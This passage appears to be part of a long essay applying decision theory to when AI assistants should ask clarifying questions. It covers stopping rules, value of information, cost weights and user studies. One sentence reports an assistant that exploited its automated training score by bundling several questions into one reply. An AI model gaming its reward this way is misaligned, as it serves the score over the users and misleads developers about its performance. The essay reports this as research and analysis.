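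Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, add that if an agent always learns through the lowest-cost sequence of steps, the cost of what it learns must depend on its prior belief. With questions, the prior affects the expected cost of the whole series, even though typing "a friend" takes a user the same effort whatever the assistant believed beforehand. The birthday message takes 1.75 questions on average, but it would take 2 if the four recipients were equally likely.

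### What it costs to be certain

The one-shot cost that corresponds to step-by-step learning depends on how the cost of each step changes as the agent becomes surer. In *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, Morris and Strack (2019) study an agent who watches a stream of noisy evidence about which of two states is true and incurs a cost for each moment of watching. The agent can choose when to stop but not what kind of evidence to watch. With two states, choosing when to stop is enough to reach any distribution of final beliefs consistent with the prior. The expected cost depends only on that distribution, not on the stopping plan used to reach it.

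If each moment costs the same, however, the result is not the entropy cost. The cost is instead proportional to the expected rise in

L(q) = q · ln(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

where q is the probability of one of the states. To get the entropy cost, the price of watching has to be proportional to q(1 − q), so that it falls towards zero as the agent becomes certain. Morris and Strack think this may suit mental effort but find it less natural for physical investigation. The table shows what it costs to go from 50/50 to various degrees of certainty under each rule, with the cost of reaching 75% set to 1.

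| Certainty reached | Entropy cost | Cost at a constant price per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 99.9% | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 5.3 | Infinite |

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, derive a general version of the constant-price rule from different assumptions. They require the cost of two independent signals to be the sum of their separate costs, so surveying 100 customers by phone costs ten times as much as surveying 10. They also require a signal that has only a 50% chance of arriving to cost half as much as one that always arrives. With a continuity condition, these requirements make the cost a weighted sum of expected log-likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly the evidence favours one state over another. The weights can differ between pairs of states, so some pairs can be harder to tell apart than others.

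Entropy violates the rule about independent signals. Suppose two customers each give the right answer to a yes/no question 75% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The first call provides 0.19 bits and the second 0.14, because the first has already removed some of the uncertainty. The total can't exceed one bit however many customers the firm calls, so at 3 per bit, a thousand calls would cost less than 3. Pomatto and colleagues compare Sims's cost to a reader's effort in absorbing the news, and their own to a newspaper's expense in producing it.

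A user who answers questions has to produce information in this sense, and a fixed cost per question adds up in the way Pomatto and colleagues require, since ten questions cost ten times as much as one. But their formula assigns an infinite cost to certainty, which is reasonable for a firm that surveys strangers about demand, whereas a tenant who knows whether they are renewing can settle the matter in one reply. For clarifying questions, it is simpler to keep the fixed cost per question and compare the particular questions the assistant could ask.

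## When to stop asking if the asker pays

When each question carries the same penalty, c, the assistant has to decide after every answer whether to ask again or produce the output. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out the best rule for this decision, called a stopping rule, for people who lose something each time they gather evidence. Suppose for now, then, that the assistant itself loses c each time it asks.

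### From sequential tests to the value of information

According to a lecture that Chase Coleman co-wrote, the problem came from Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who worked for the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. It led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, the study of tests whose length depends on the results so far. Wald (1945) published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

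Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a batch of shells is good or bad, and knows what share of shells would be duds in each case. In Wald's test, the inspector fires one shell at a time, whereas a conventional test fixes the number of shells in advance. After each shot, the inspector calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. The inspector rejects the batch if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise fires another shell. For a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one, the limits are about 19 and 1/19.

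Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that Wald's test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates as low, whichever hypothesis is true. If each observation is a normally distributed measurement and both error risks are 5%, Wald's test needs about half as many observations on average as the conventional test.

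Wald's test takes the error rates as given. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) instead derives the acceptable risk of error from the cost of each observation and of each wrong action. It also allows more than two actions. At each stage, the decision maker either stops and acts or takes another observation.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) adapted these ideas to business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They calculate the expected value of the information a sample would provide and subtract the expected cost of the sample. The subtraction makes sense only if both are in the same unit, which need not be money. A clinic director might measure everything in patients cured, and a manager who would pay D dollars to avoid an administrative annoyance can count it as a loss of D dollars. Subtracting the effort of answering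 a question from the value of a letter also requires a common unit.

Two pieces of information can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Ronald Howard gave an early example in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs would add 1/96 and learning the rival bid 27/96, but learning both would add 29/96. If the company knows only the rival bid, it can win by bidding just below it, but may still lose money on the contract. If it also knows its costs, it can avoid that loss.

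### The value of asking again

To decide whether to ask a question, the assistant has to consider what it might ask afterwards. Let W(b) be the expected value, after costs, of following the best plan from belief b. Then

W(b) = max{ V(b), max_q [ −c + Σ p(y) · W(b_y) ] }

As before, V(b) is the value of acting now. The expression in square brackets is the expected value of asking question q. The assistant loses c, hears answer y with probability p(y), and continues with the best plan from the updated belief b_y. The inner maximum is taken over the possible questions, and the outer one is taken over asking and acting now.

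Because W appears on both sides, the assistant has to work backwards. When no questions are left, W(b) equals V(b). From there it can calculate the value of having one question left, then two, and so on. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend the same procedure for decision trees in general.

The landlord letter is worth 10 only if both details are right, and at a price of 3 per question, the best plan was to ask about both. The table shows how the recursion, starting from the end, leads to that plan.

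| Answers so far | Act now | Ask once, then act | Ask once, then follow the best plan | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 |

### Looking one question ahead

The one-step rule avoids most of this work by assuming that the assistant will act straight after the next answer. In the recursion, V(b_y) replaces W(b_y), and the assistant asks question q only if

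Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b) > c

The left-hand side is the value of information of that single question. Dong and colleagues use this rule in their assistant.

In the landlord example, the rule gives the wrong result at a price of 3 per question. The first answer raises the letter's expected value by only 2.5, so the assistant doesn't ask and writes a letter worth 2.5 on average. Asking both questions would have added 7.5 for a total price of 6. The rule fails in the same way at any price between 2.5 and 3.75 per question.

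The problem gets worse as the number of details grows. With eight open details of the same all-or-nothing kind, the first answer adds only 0.04. If each question subtracts 0.5, asking all eight would leave a net value of 6, but an assistant using the one-step rule would guess without asking any.

Unreliable evidence can cause the same failure. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a user wants a long email, and the right style is worth 6 and the wrong one 2. It can ask two indirect questions, each of which independently points to the right style 75% of the time. If the first answer points to a short email, the probability of "long" falls to 57%, and the assistant still writes a long one, so the first question has no value on its own. If both answers point to a short email, the probability falls to 31% and the assistant switches. The possibility of switching raises the expected payoff by 0.25.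 The assistant asks the second question only if the first answer points to "short", so it asks 1.35 questions on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each question subtracts less than about 0.19 from the payoff. Under the one-step rule, it would never ask. Wald's inspector would have the same problem, because a single shell rarely changes the decision about a batch.

The one-step rule can make the assistant stop too early but never too late. If asking one question and then acting is better than acting now, the best plan that starts with that question is also better than acting now. The assistant is therefore right to ask something, though it may choose the wrong question.

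### When the one-step rule is exact

The one-step rule is exact when only one useful question is left, because there is nothing further to plan. It is also exact when the details are independent and each contributes separately to the output's value. In the version of the landlord letter that is worth 5 for each correct detail, the assistant should ask both questions at any price below 2.5 and neither at any price above it, as the rule recommends.

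More generally, stopping when no single question is worth its price is correct if no later answer could make one worth asking. Statisticians call this the monotone case. Suppose a plan continues from that point with a limited number of questions. The last question on each branch adds less than its price, so removing it improves the plan. The same then applies to the question before it, and so on until no questions are left. The all-or-nothing letter does not meet this condition at a price of 3, because the first answer raises the value of the other question from 2.5 to 5.

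Real requests probably fall between these cases. An itinerary with the wrong kind of restaurant is still useful, so a question about food helps about as much whether or not the assistant also asks about museums. A booking form with one wrong field may be useless, which makes it more like the letter.

### Planning further ahead

Looking two questions ahead is enough for the landlord letter, but it can make the assistant stop too early on a letter with three all-or-nothing details. At a price of 2 per question, two answers raise the expected value from 1.25 to 5, a gain of 3.75 for a price of 4, so they aren't worth asking for on their own. A third answer would raise the value to 10, so all three together are worth asking for, with a gain of 8.75 for a price of 6. The same problem can occur with any limit on how many questions ahead the assistant looks, if the request has one more such detail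 than the limit.

Longer plans also take much more computation. Suppose there are ten yes/no questions the assistant could ask. To look one question ahead, it has to work out 20 posterior beliefs, one for each possible answer to each question. Looking two questions ahead involves 20 × 18 = 360 sequences of answers, three ahead involves 5,760, and five ahead involves nearly a million.

If the order of the answers doesn't matter, many of these sequences lead to the same belief. Each of the 10 questions is then unasked, answered yes or answered no, which gives at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A formal model can handle that many, but 20 questions give about 3.5 billion. An assistant that prompts a language model for each belief can handle far fewer. Dong and colleagues use this approach and keep the calculation feasible by looking one question ahead and using only questions with a fixed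 set of answers.

Raiffa and Schlaifer offer a check that takes less computation. They point out that further evidence is never worth more than the expected loss from acting without perfect information. For the landlord letter, perfect information would add 7.5, so at a price of 3 per question the assistant should never plan to ask more than two. In the earlier case where the assistant is 95% sure of each detail, it can use this check to rule out asking at a price of 1 without evaluating any questions.

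This check complements the one-step rule. The assistant should ask if a single question is worth more than its price, and stop if even perfect information is worth less than the price of one question. It has to plan further ahead only when the price lies between those two values, although for the landlord letter that range is wide, from 2.5 to 7.5.

### One at a time or in a batch

The assistant can put several questions in one message instead of waiting for each answer. If the only drawback of asking is a fixed penalty per question, this can't be better than asking one at a time, because the assistant could always ask the same questions separately without stopping early.

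Howard's contract shows how much that chance can be worth. Suppose each fact costs the company 3/96. Buying both at once yields a net gain of 29/96 − 6/96 = 23/96, which is less than the 24/96 from buying only the rival bid. But if the company learns the rival bid first, it can then decide whether to pay to learn its own costs. If the rival bid is above 1, the company wants the contract whatever its costs are. At this price, learning its costs is worthwhile only if the rival bid is between 0.25 and 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. This plan yields a net gain of 25/96.

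Asking one question at a time saves nothing with the landlord letter, because the assistant needs both answers whatever the first one is. It saves little with the birthday message to a friend, parent, colleague or neighbour. The assistant can identify the recipient with an average of 1.75 questions if it asks them one at a time in the best order, or with two if it asks them together: whether the recipient is a friend or parent, and whether they are a friend or colleague.

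Timing matters less if the agent can choose any signal, as in Sims's model. *Time preference and information acquisition* (Zhong, 2017) studies an agent who can learn only a limited amount per period and wants to reach a given level of knowledge. All plans that waste none of this capacity take the same time on average, so they are equally good if each period of delay does the same harm. But questions usually waste capacity. If the assistant asks about the neighbour, then the colleague, then the parent, it ends up with the same knowledge but needs 2.6 questions on average, because it can mostly predict the early answers.

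Batches become more attractive if each message has its own cost, such as the wait for a reply. Suppose each message costs k, on top of c per question. For the birthday message, asking one question at a time costs 1.75(c + k) on average, while the batch costs 2c + k. The batch costs less if k is more than a third of c.

Batching questions can also correct the failure of the one-step rule. If the assistant treats the two questions about the landlord letter as a single option with a price of 6, it calculates a gain of 7.5 and asks both. But batching gives the assistant more options to evaluate. Ten questions form 45 pairs and 1,023 batches of any size, including single questions.

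### How people decide whether to ask

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost. In their first experiment, 125 participants chose replies in scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer was looking for. The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of the two.

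With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. This matches the theory's prediction that uncertainty leads people to ask only if the alternatives to asking are bad enough.

In the second experiment, 120 participants read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways. They had one, two or three possible actions, such as opening different cabinets. A mistake could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

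Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there were two possible actions instead of one, but didn't rise further with three. Ratings for acting directly fell with each added action. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, where people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the actions.

Participants rated asking only about 4 points higher when a mistake would be serious than when it would be trivial. Uncertainty had a similar effect whether mistakes were trivial (19 points) or serious (21 points), so the second experiment is much weaker evidence than the first that uncertainty and the seriousness of mistakes interact. Participants favoured asking even when the only risk was opening the wrong cabinet. They may have seen a question as almost no trouble, which is easy to do when the conversation is imagined.

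To explain the first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues built a model based on **expected regret**, which is how much a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information (equivalently, the value of perfect information). In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret and passes one half at a threshold. They estimated this threshold at 0.18, on a scale where the ideal reply is worth 1 and listing the wrong kind of drink is worth 0.

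In the model, the interaction arises because the bartender's uncertainty affects expected regret with eight drinks but not with four. With four drinks, listing everything is the best reply whether or not the bartender knows what the customer wants, so expected regret is 0.11 in both cases, the fitted loss from listing everything. With eight drinks, that loss is 0.32, which is also the expected regret if the bartender is unsure. If the bartender is fairly sure, listing only the likelier kind is better, and expected regret falls to 0.17. For eight drinks, the formula therefore gives a 62% chance of asking if the bartender is unsure and 49% if the bartender is fairly sure.

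The model reproduced how often participants asked and fitted the data better than versions without cost or without uncertainty. It fitted the full set of replies less well, partly because participants tended to choose the kind of drink mentioned last in the scenario. The gradual rise also differs from the stopping rule, under which a person would always ask above the threshold and never below it.

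These experiments don't show whether people plan several questions ahead. In the bar, one answer gives the bartender all the relevant information, so the one-step rule and the full recursion lead to the same choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues also didn't vary the cost of asking, though they suggest that future studies could do so through time pressure or social context. In the second experiment, participants read that they shared the other person's goals, so the results are weak evidence about people who can pass the cost of a question on to someone else.

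## Whether the rule holds when the user pays

The stopping rule in the previous section assumes that whoever asks a question also loses c by asking it. When an AI assistant asks, the user loses c instead. The rule still gives the right number of questions if three premises hold:

- **Value:** the assistant values every possible output exactly as the user does.
- **Weight:** the assistant counts the user's effort in full, without discounting or inflating it.
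- **Knowledge:** the assistant knows how much effort each answer takes.

Let V be the value of the output, n the number of questions, and w the **cost weight**, which is 1 if the assistant counts the user's effort in full. The user wants the plan that maximizes the expected value of V − c · n, and the assistant picks the plan that maximizes the expected value of V − w · c · n. If w = 1 and both use the same V and c, they are solving the same problem. The calculation doesn't depend on who makes the effort, so the recursion and the one-step rule carry over unchanged.

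Dong and colleagues build all three premises into their assistant and set c themselves in each test. Their results therefore show how well an assistant can use a known cost, but not whether it could find out a real user's cost.

### Valuing the output as the user does

The score developers use to train an assistant may not match what users want. Pranav M R and colleagues rewarded their assistant for the share of missing details that ended up in its description of an image. They acknowledge that this score can't show how much each detail matters or whether a higher score leaves users more satisfied.

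A mismatch can change the number of questions. Suppose the landlord letter is worth 10 to the user only if both details are right, but the assistant's training gave 5 for each correct detail. If each question subtracts 3 from the user's payoff, the assistant guesses, because by its training a question adds only 2.5. The user gets a letter worth 2.5 on average, instead of the 4 they would have had after two questions. The assistant can also ask too many questions. If the user values each detail at 5 but the assistant treats the letter as worthless unless both are right, it asks both questions and leaves the user with 4 instead of 5.

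An assistant can also overstate the value of every output by the same proportion. If it doubles every value, treating the letter as worth 20 instead of 10, it asks the same number of questions as it would if it counted only half of the user's effort.

### Counting the user's effort in full

At a price of 4 per question, the user is better off with a guess, worth 2.5, than with two questions, which leave 2. An assistant with w = 0.5 counts only half of the total price of 8, so it values asking at 10 − 4 = 6 and asks. At this price, any weight below about 0.94 leads to the same mistake.

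If w is above 1, the assistant asks too few questions. At a price of 2, two questions would leave the user with 6, but an assistant with w = 2 calculates 10 − 8 = 2, so it guesses instead. The table shows what the user ends up with at three prices.

| Cost weight | Asks both questions if c is below | User's net value at c = 2 | At c = 4 | At c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
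| 1 | 3.75 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If an assistant asks too few questions, the user loses at most 7.5, the value of perfect information about the letter. But an assistant that gives effort no weight would ask however much effort answering took, so the user's loss is limited only by their willingness to keep answering.

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a helper with w = 0. An adviser gives information to someone who finds it costly to process, and wants that person to decide well but ignores the effort involved. The paper shows that sharing all the information is always best only when there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the person may attend to the wrong ones, and the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information.

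The follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. Answers closer to the right one score more. When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher can raise the expected score by presenting some of the true or false answers as uncertain.

An assistant that cared only about the letter might limit its questions for a similar reason, if a long list led the user to answer the important ones carelessly. But this restraint doesn't replace giving proper weight to the user's effort. The student could have ignored the extra information, so withholding it can't make the student better off once effort is included, even if the exam score rises.

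### What training teaches about asking

Developers usually don't set w directly. It results from how they train the assistant, and one common method may discourage questions. In this method, annotators read a conversation and choose the best of several possible next replies. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies like the chosen ones.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that a clarifying question is hard to judge because its benefit comes in a later reply. An annotator may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. The researchers speculate that this preference is why assistants often answer ambiguous requests without asking. If they are right, annotators see the delay a question causes but not the better answer it leads to, and the assistant learns to behave as if w were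 well above 1.

Their remedy is to have annotators answer the clarifying question and read the assistant's next reply before comparing the responses. They tested this with simulated users on factual queries, many of which had several acceptable answers. Each simulated user wanted one of them. A response scored higher the more of these users it satisfied, and ties went to the direct answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi applied the method to three small language models. After training on these two-step ratings, the models' answers scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on F1, a 0–100 measure of how well they matched the expected answers, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when the reward was based on ratings of single replies. All the models in this comparison asked one question every time, so the results show that two-step ratings teach better questions, but not that single-reply ratings make assistants ask fewer.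 The simulated users had also seen the correct answer, unlike a real person asking a factual question, so hints in their replies may account for some of the gain over answering directly.

Another version could choose whether to ask. Two-step training raised the share of queries on which it asked from 12–43%, depending on the model, to 56–61%. Its answers improved by 1 to 4 points, but it was poor at choosing when to ask. For the model tested in most detail, its choices matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Only the tie rule discouraged asking, so a question counted as worthwhile if it satisfied even one more simulated user, which amounts to a cost weight close to zero.

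In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches more directly by training some versions of an assistant on a score for the immediate reply and others on a score for simulated continuations of the conversation. On a document-editing task, the versions trained on continuations wrote better documents with less text to read, and a language model rated those versions as more interactive. When a user asked for a function to split a text file into words, code that guessed the user's preferences scored higher on the helpfulness of the immediate reply, but a reply that asked about those preferences scored higher on the whole conversation.

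On a separate test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The reward may help explain why it asked more often in both cases. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for the text users have to read and write, but cap it at 1. They also add a bonus of up to 1 for engagement, as judged by a language model, so a very engaging conversation can cancel the whole penalty.

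Other developers reward questions directly. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the assistant loses 2 points for answering too early and gains between 0.8 and 1 for asking about missing information. The reward is the same however much effort the user needs to reply, which makes w effectively negative. This does less harm in training, where every request lacks information, than it might with real users whose requests are already clear.

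Some reward of this kind may be necessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports that removing a bonus for deciding to ask made an assistant ask much less often about ambiguous queries. With neither this bonus nor a second reward for informative questions, it asked about only 9% of them.

Scoring whole conversations doesn't guarantee useful questions either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant learned to exploit weaknesses in the automated score used to train it, partly by putting several questions in the same reply. Its score kept rising while its performance on a separate test improved and then declined.

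Assistants without special training in clarification may ask questions that help nobody. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), users referred ambiguously to objects, and a standard assistant decided whether to ask which one they meant. It identified the right object 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version that never asked. After a deduction for its questions, it scored 0.486, while the other version scored 0.584. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the user's shopping cart.

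### What the provider gains

The company that runs the assistant may have a financial reason to prefer longer or shorter conversations. If it sells advertising or charges by the amount of text, each extra exchange can bring in money. If users pay a flat monthly fee, each exchange uses computing power without adding revenue, although a question may still save the company money by preventing a long report that the user would have rejected.

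Suppose the provider gains m from each question, and the assistant's training reflects this gain as well as the user's interests. The assistant then acts as if each answer reduced the user's payoff by c − m instead of c. If c = 4 and m = 1, it acts as if c were 3, asks both questions about the landlord letter and leaves the user 0.5 worse off than a guess would. If c = 3 and the provider loses 1 from each question (m = −1), the assistant acts as if c were 4 and guesses, leaving the user with 2.5 instead of 4.

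The interests of the provider and the user can also coincide. In a study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people tried to reproduce pictures with the help of two assistants, one of which had been trained to ask better questions. The trained assistant generated an average of 2,698 tokens (pieces of text, including its internal reasoning) per picture, and the untrained one 5,563. With the trained assistant, people also answered fewer questions and got closer to the target picture.

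A provider that wants users to return has a reason to keep w close to 1. But this incentive works only if users can tell when a question wasted their time. They notice the effort of answering, but they don't see the letter the assistant would have written without asking.

### Costs the assistant can't see

A tenant on a phone may find it harder to answer a question than one at a desk, and the assistant often can't tell which one it is talking to. Suppose half of all users lose 1 per answer and the other half lose 6. The average loss is 3.5, just below the 3.75 at which asking about the landlord letter stops being worthwhile.

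An assistant that knows only the average effort per answer can use it in place of c, because the formula subtracts effort. It then asks everyone both questions, for an average net value of 3, compared with 2.5 for asking none. This is the right choice given what it knows, but users who lose 1 per answer end up with 8, while those who lose 6 end up with −2. If the assistant knew how much each user loses per answer, it would ask only those who lose 1, and the average would rise to 5.25.

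A skip button can recover most of this difference. If reading a question and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, users who find answering a lot of effort can skip and end up with 1.5, which brings the average to 4.75. A user who writes "just do it" in the original request doesn't even have to read the question.

Skipping a question also gives the assistant evidence about how much the user loses by answering. Suppose users who lose 6 per answer skip 90% of the time, and users who lose 1 skip 20% of the time for other reasons, such as not knowing the answer. After a skip, the probability that the user loses 6 per answer rises from 50% to 82%, and the expected loss per answer rises from 3.5 to 5.1. The assistant should then stop asking. After an answer, the expected loss falls to 1.6, so the assistant should ask the other question.

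People also skip questions they consider pointless, so an assistant that treated every early exit as a sign of impatience would often be wrong. Participants in the picture study could stop answering whenever they liked, and they answered an average of 4.90 questions per picture with the untrained assistant and 2.81 with the trained one. The same people used both, so differences in patience between people can't explain the gap. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. However, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so each one may have taken more effort.

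The same researchers tried to prepare an assistant for hidden differences in users' patience. They trained one version with simulated users who answered every question and another with simulated users who could stop at a random point. In tests with impatient simulated users, the second version recovered 65.9% of the missing details and the first recovered 69.1%. This may be because the simulated users' patience was unrelated to the questions or the request, so the assistant had no clues to learn from.

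Asking users how much they lose per answer works only if they have a reason to be honest. If w = 1, they do, because the assistant will use the figure exactly as they would. If w = 0.5, a user who loses 4 per answer has to claim to lose more than 7.5 to stop the assistant from asking. Giving users' effort too little weight therefore also makes it harder to learn what that effort is.

### Letting users set the threshold

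*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a practical way to base the decision on the user's own values. Horvitz worked on LookOut, a Microsoft system that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The best choice depended on that probability and on how good each action would be for the user. The table illustrates this with made-up utilities.

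| Action | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1 | 0.2 |

With these values, the system should do nothing if the probability is below 22%, ask if it is between 22% and 86%, and act without asking if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that being asked is worth 0.2 less in both cases, the system should ask only if the probability is between 44% and 57%.

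LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Either method let users decide how much an interruption counted, so it addresses both the weight and the knowledge premises. LookOut also made questions easy to ignore. If the user didn't respond, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then apologised and disappeared.

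The system could also learn about timing from behaviour. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept scheduling help after opening a longer email, and LookOut could adjust its delay to each user's habits. These studies measured when people were ready for help, not whether custom thresholds left them better off. People also may not know which threshold suits them until they have used the system for a while.

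### Who sets the terms of the effort

Even if all three premises hold, the user may do worse than Sims's agent, who decides what to look at and how closely. In a conversation, the assistant chooses the question and the user has to respond to it.

For example, the tenant might have last year's letter, which would settle both open details. If pasting it takes 3 units of effort, the tenant ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. An assistant that considers only two yes/no questions, at 4 units each, would correctly decide that neither is worth asking and would guess instead. The tenant then gets 2.5 because the assistant didn't consider asking for the letter. An assistant could invite the user to send anything relevant, but this helps only if the user can work out what the assistant needs.

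The quality of a question also depends on the assistant's own effort, such as rereading the conversation to find a simpler way to ask. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004) study this kind of problem in *Modes of Communication*. In their model, a sender puts effort x into explaining something and a receiver puts effort y into understanding it. The probability of success is x · y, and each bears the burden of their own effort.

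Suppose success is worth 1 to each of them, and making effort e reduces a person's own payoff by 2.5e³/3. If each considers only their own payoff, both choose an effort of 0.4, and communication succeeds 16% of the time. To maximize their combined payoff, each would choose 0.8. Communication would then succeed 64% of the time, and each would have a payoff of 0.21 instead of 0.11. Although they want the same outcome, both make too little effort because neither counts the benefit to the other.

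Communication can also break down completely. If each person has to spend a further 0.12 to get started, neither gains on net when they choose separately, so neither makes any effort, even though the joint plan would still be worthwhile. Dewatripont and Tirole also show that first impressions matter when the receiver doesn't know how motivated the sender is. If an early attempt fails, the receiver becomes more doubtful and may stop listening. A confusing first question from an assistant could plausibly have the same effect.

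An assistant that satisfies the weight premise should do better. If only the user benefits from the letter, and the assistant counts that benefit and the user's effort as its own, both have reason to choose the levels of effort that are best overall. The assistant will then work harder on a question if this saves the user more effort than it adds for the assistant. The user still has to expect a worthwhile question before making any effort to answer it.

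### One policy for millions of conversations

Maćkowiak and colleagues expect rational inattention to fit repeated decisions best, so in one respect it suits an assistant better than the user. A tenant may write to a landlord about a lease once a year, but an assistant might handle similar requests thousands of times a day, which makes it worth the effort for its developers to work out a good policy.

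They can also use past conversations to estimate how often tenants want to renew and which answers change the letter. This matters because, as Maćkowiak and colleagues note, a wrong prior affects what an agent attends to as well as what it decides. An assistant that wrongly believes almost everyone wants to renew won't ask the question that would correct that belief.

Repetition doesn't remove every difference from Sims's model. An assistant can't combine the details of different users' letters into a single question, as an efficient code would. It may also get little feedback. Unlike a personnel manager, who can see how new employees perform, an assistant rarely finds out whether the tenant sent the letter or how much effort it took to answer the questions.

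Developers who check only the quality of the output can therefore repeat the same mistake on a large scale. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that measures both the result and the efficiency of clarification, found that high accuracy doesn't always go with a good policy for asking questions. If an assistant with w = 0.5 writes a million landlord letters for users who lose 4 per answer, each user ends up 0.5 worse off than with a guess. Checking only the letters wouldn't reveal this loss, because every letter would be correct.

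## What a question costs the person who answers it

If an assistant asks a question before writing a tenant's letter to their landlord, the tenant has to read the question, work out the answer and type it. They also have to interrupt whatever they were doing and wait longer for the letter. They may have to reveal something private too, for example if the assistant asks why they are leaving.

The form of a question mainly affects how much the user has to read, think and type. A yes/no question is quick to read and takes one click, but the assistant may need to ask several. A list of options takes longer to read, but the user doesn't have to think of the possible answers. With an open question, the user has to think of an answer and type it, but that answer may settle several details at once. How much a question interrupts the user or keeps them waiting depends more on when the assistant asks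 it. The loss of privacy depends mostly on the subject, but the form can reduce it, as when a tenant can click "personal reasons" instead of describing a divorce.

The formula in *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of these parts separate. It subtracts one term for interrupting the user, another for the burden of the question and a third for lost privacy, each with its own weight. A designer can also cap the total of each, and every cap then has a shadow price, like λ in Sims's model. Separate caps make sense because a user may not feel that a shorter question makes up for having revealed an illness. The survey gives no values for the weights.

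### How long an answer takes

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) timed crowd workers as they answered questions. The workers read a product description and then had to find the product in an online shop. The system asked whether a particular word or feature was relevant to the product, and they clicked "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

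In one version, the system corrected the mistakes of its 53 participants before using their answers. They took 7.1 seconds per answer on average, with a median of 5.0. In the other version, the system used the answers of 48 participants as given, and the average was 6.2 seconds. "Not sure" took 10.8 seconds on average, while correct answers took 6.6. Both needed only one click, so most of the difference probably came from thinking. Real shoppers may need longer, because these participants had just read what they were supposed to want.

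*Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) timed 81 crowd workers. The workers took an average of 8.3 seconds to answer a clarifying question or pick one of four suggested queries, and 29.3 seconds to write their own query. The 8.3-second average combines answering and picking, so it can't show how much longer typing takes than clicking.

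In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each recommendation, choosing between two options each time. They reported little extra effort (an average rating of 2.8 out of 7) and were more satisfied with the assistant than participants who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9). But they were paid and the decisions were imaginary, so they didn't have to interrupt anything else or reveal real secrets to answer.

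None of these studies measured c, the penalty per question in the stopping rule. That would require finding out how much value people would give up to avoid a question, for example by letting them choose between answering and accepting a worse result. Dong and colleagues call accurately modelling this mental effort "a major, open research challenge".

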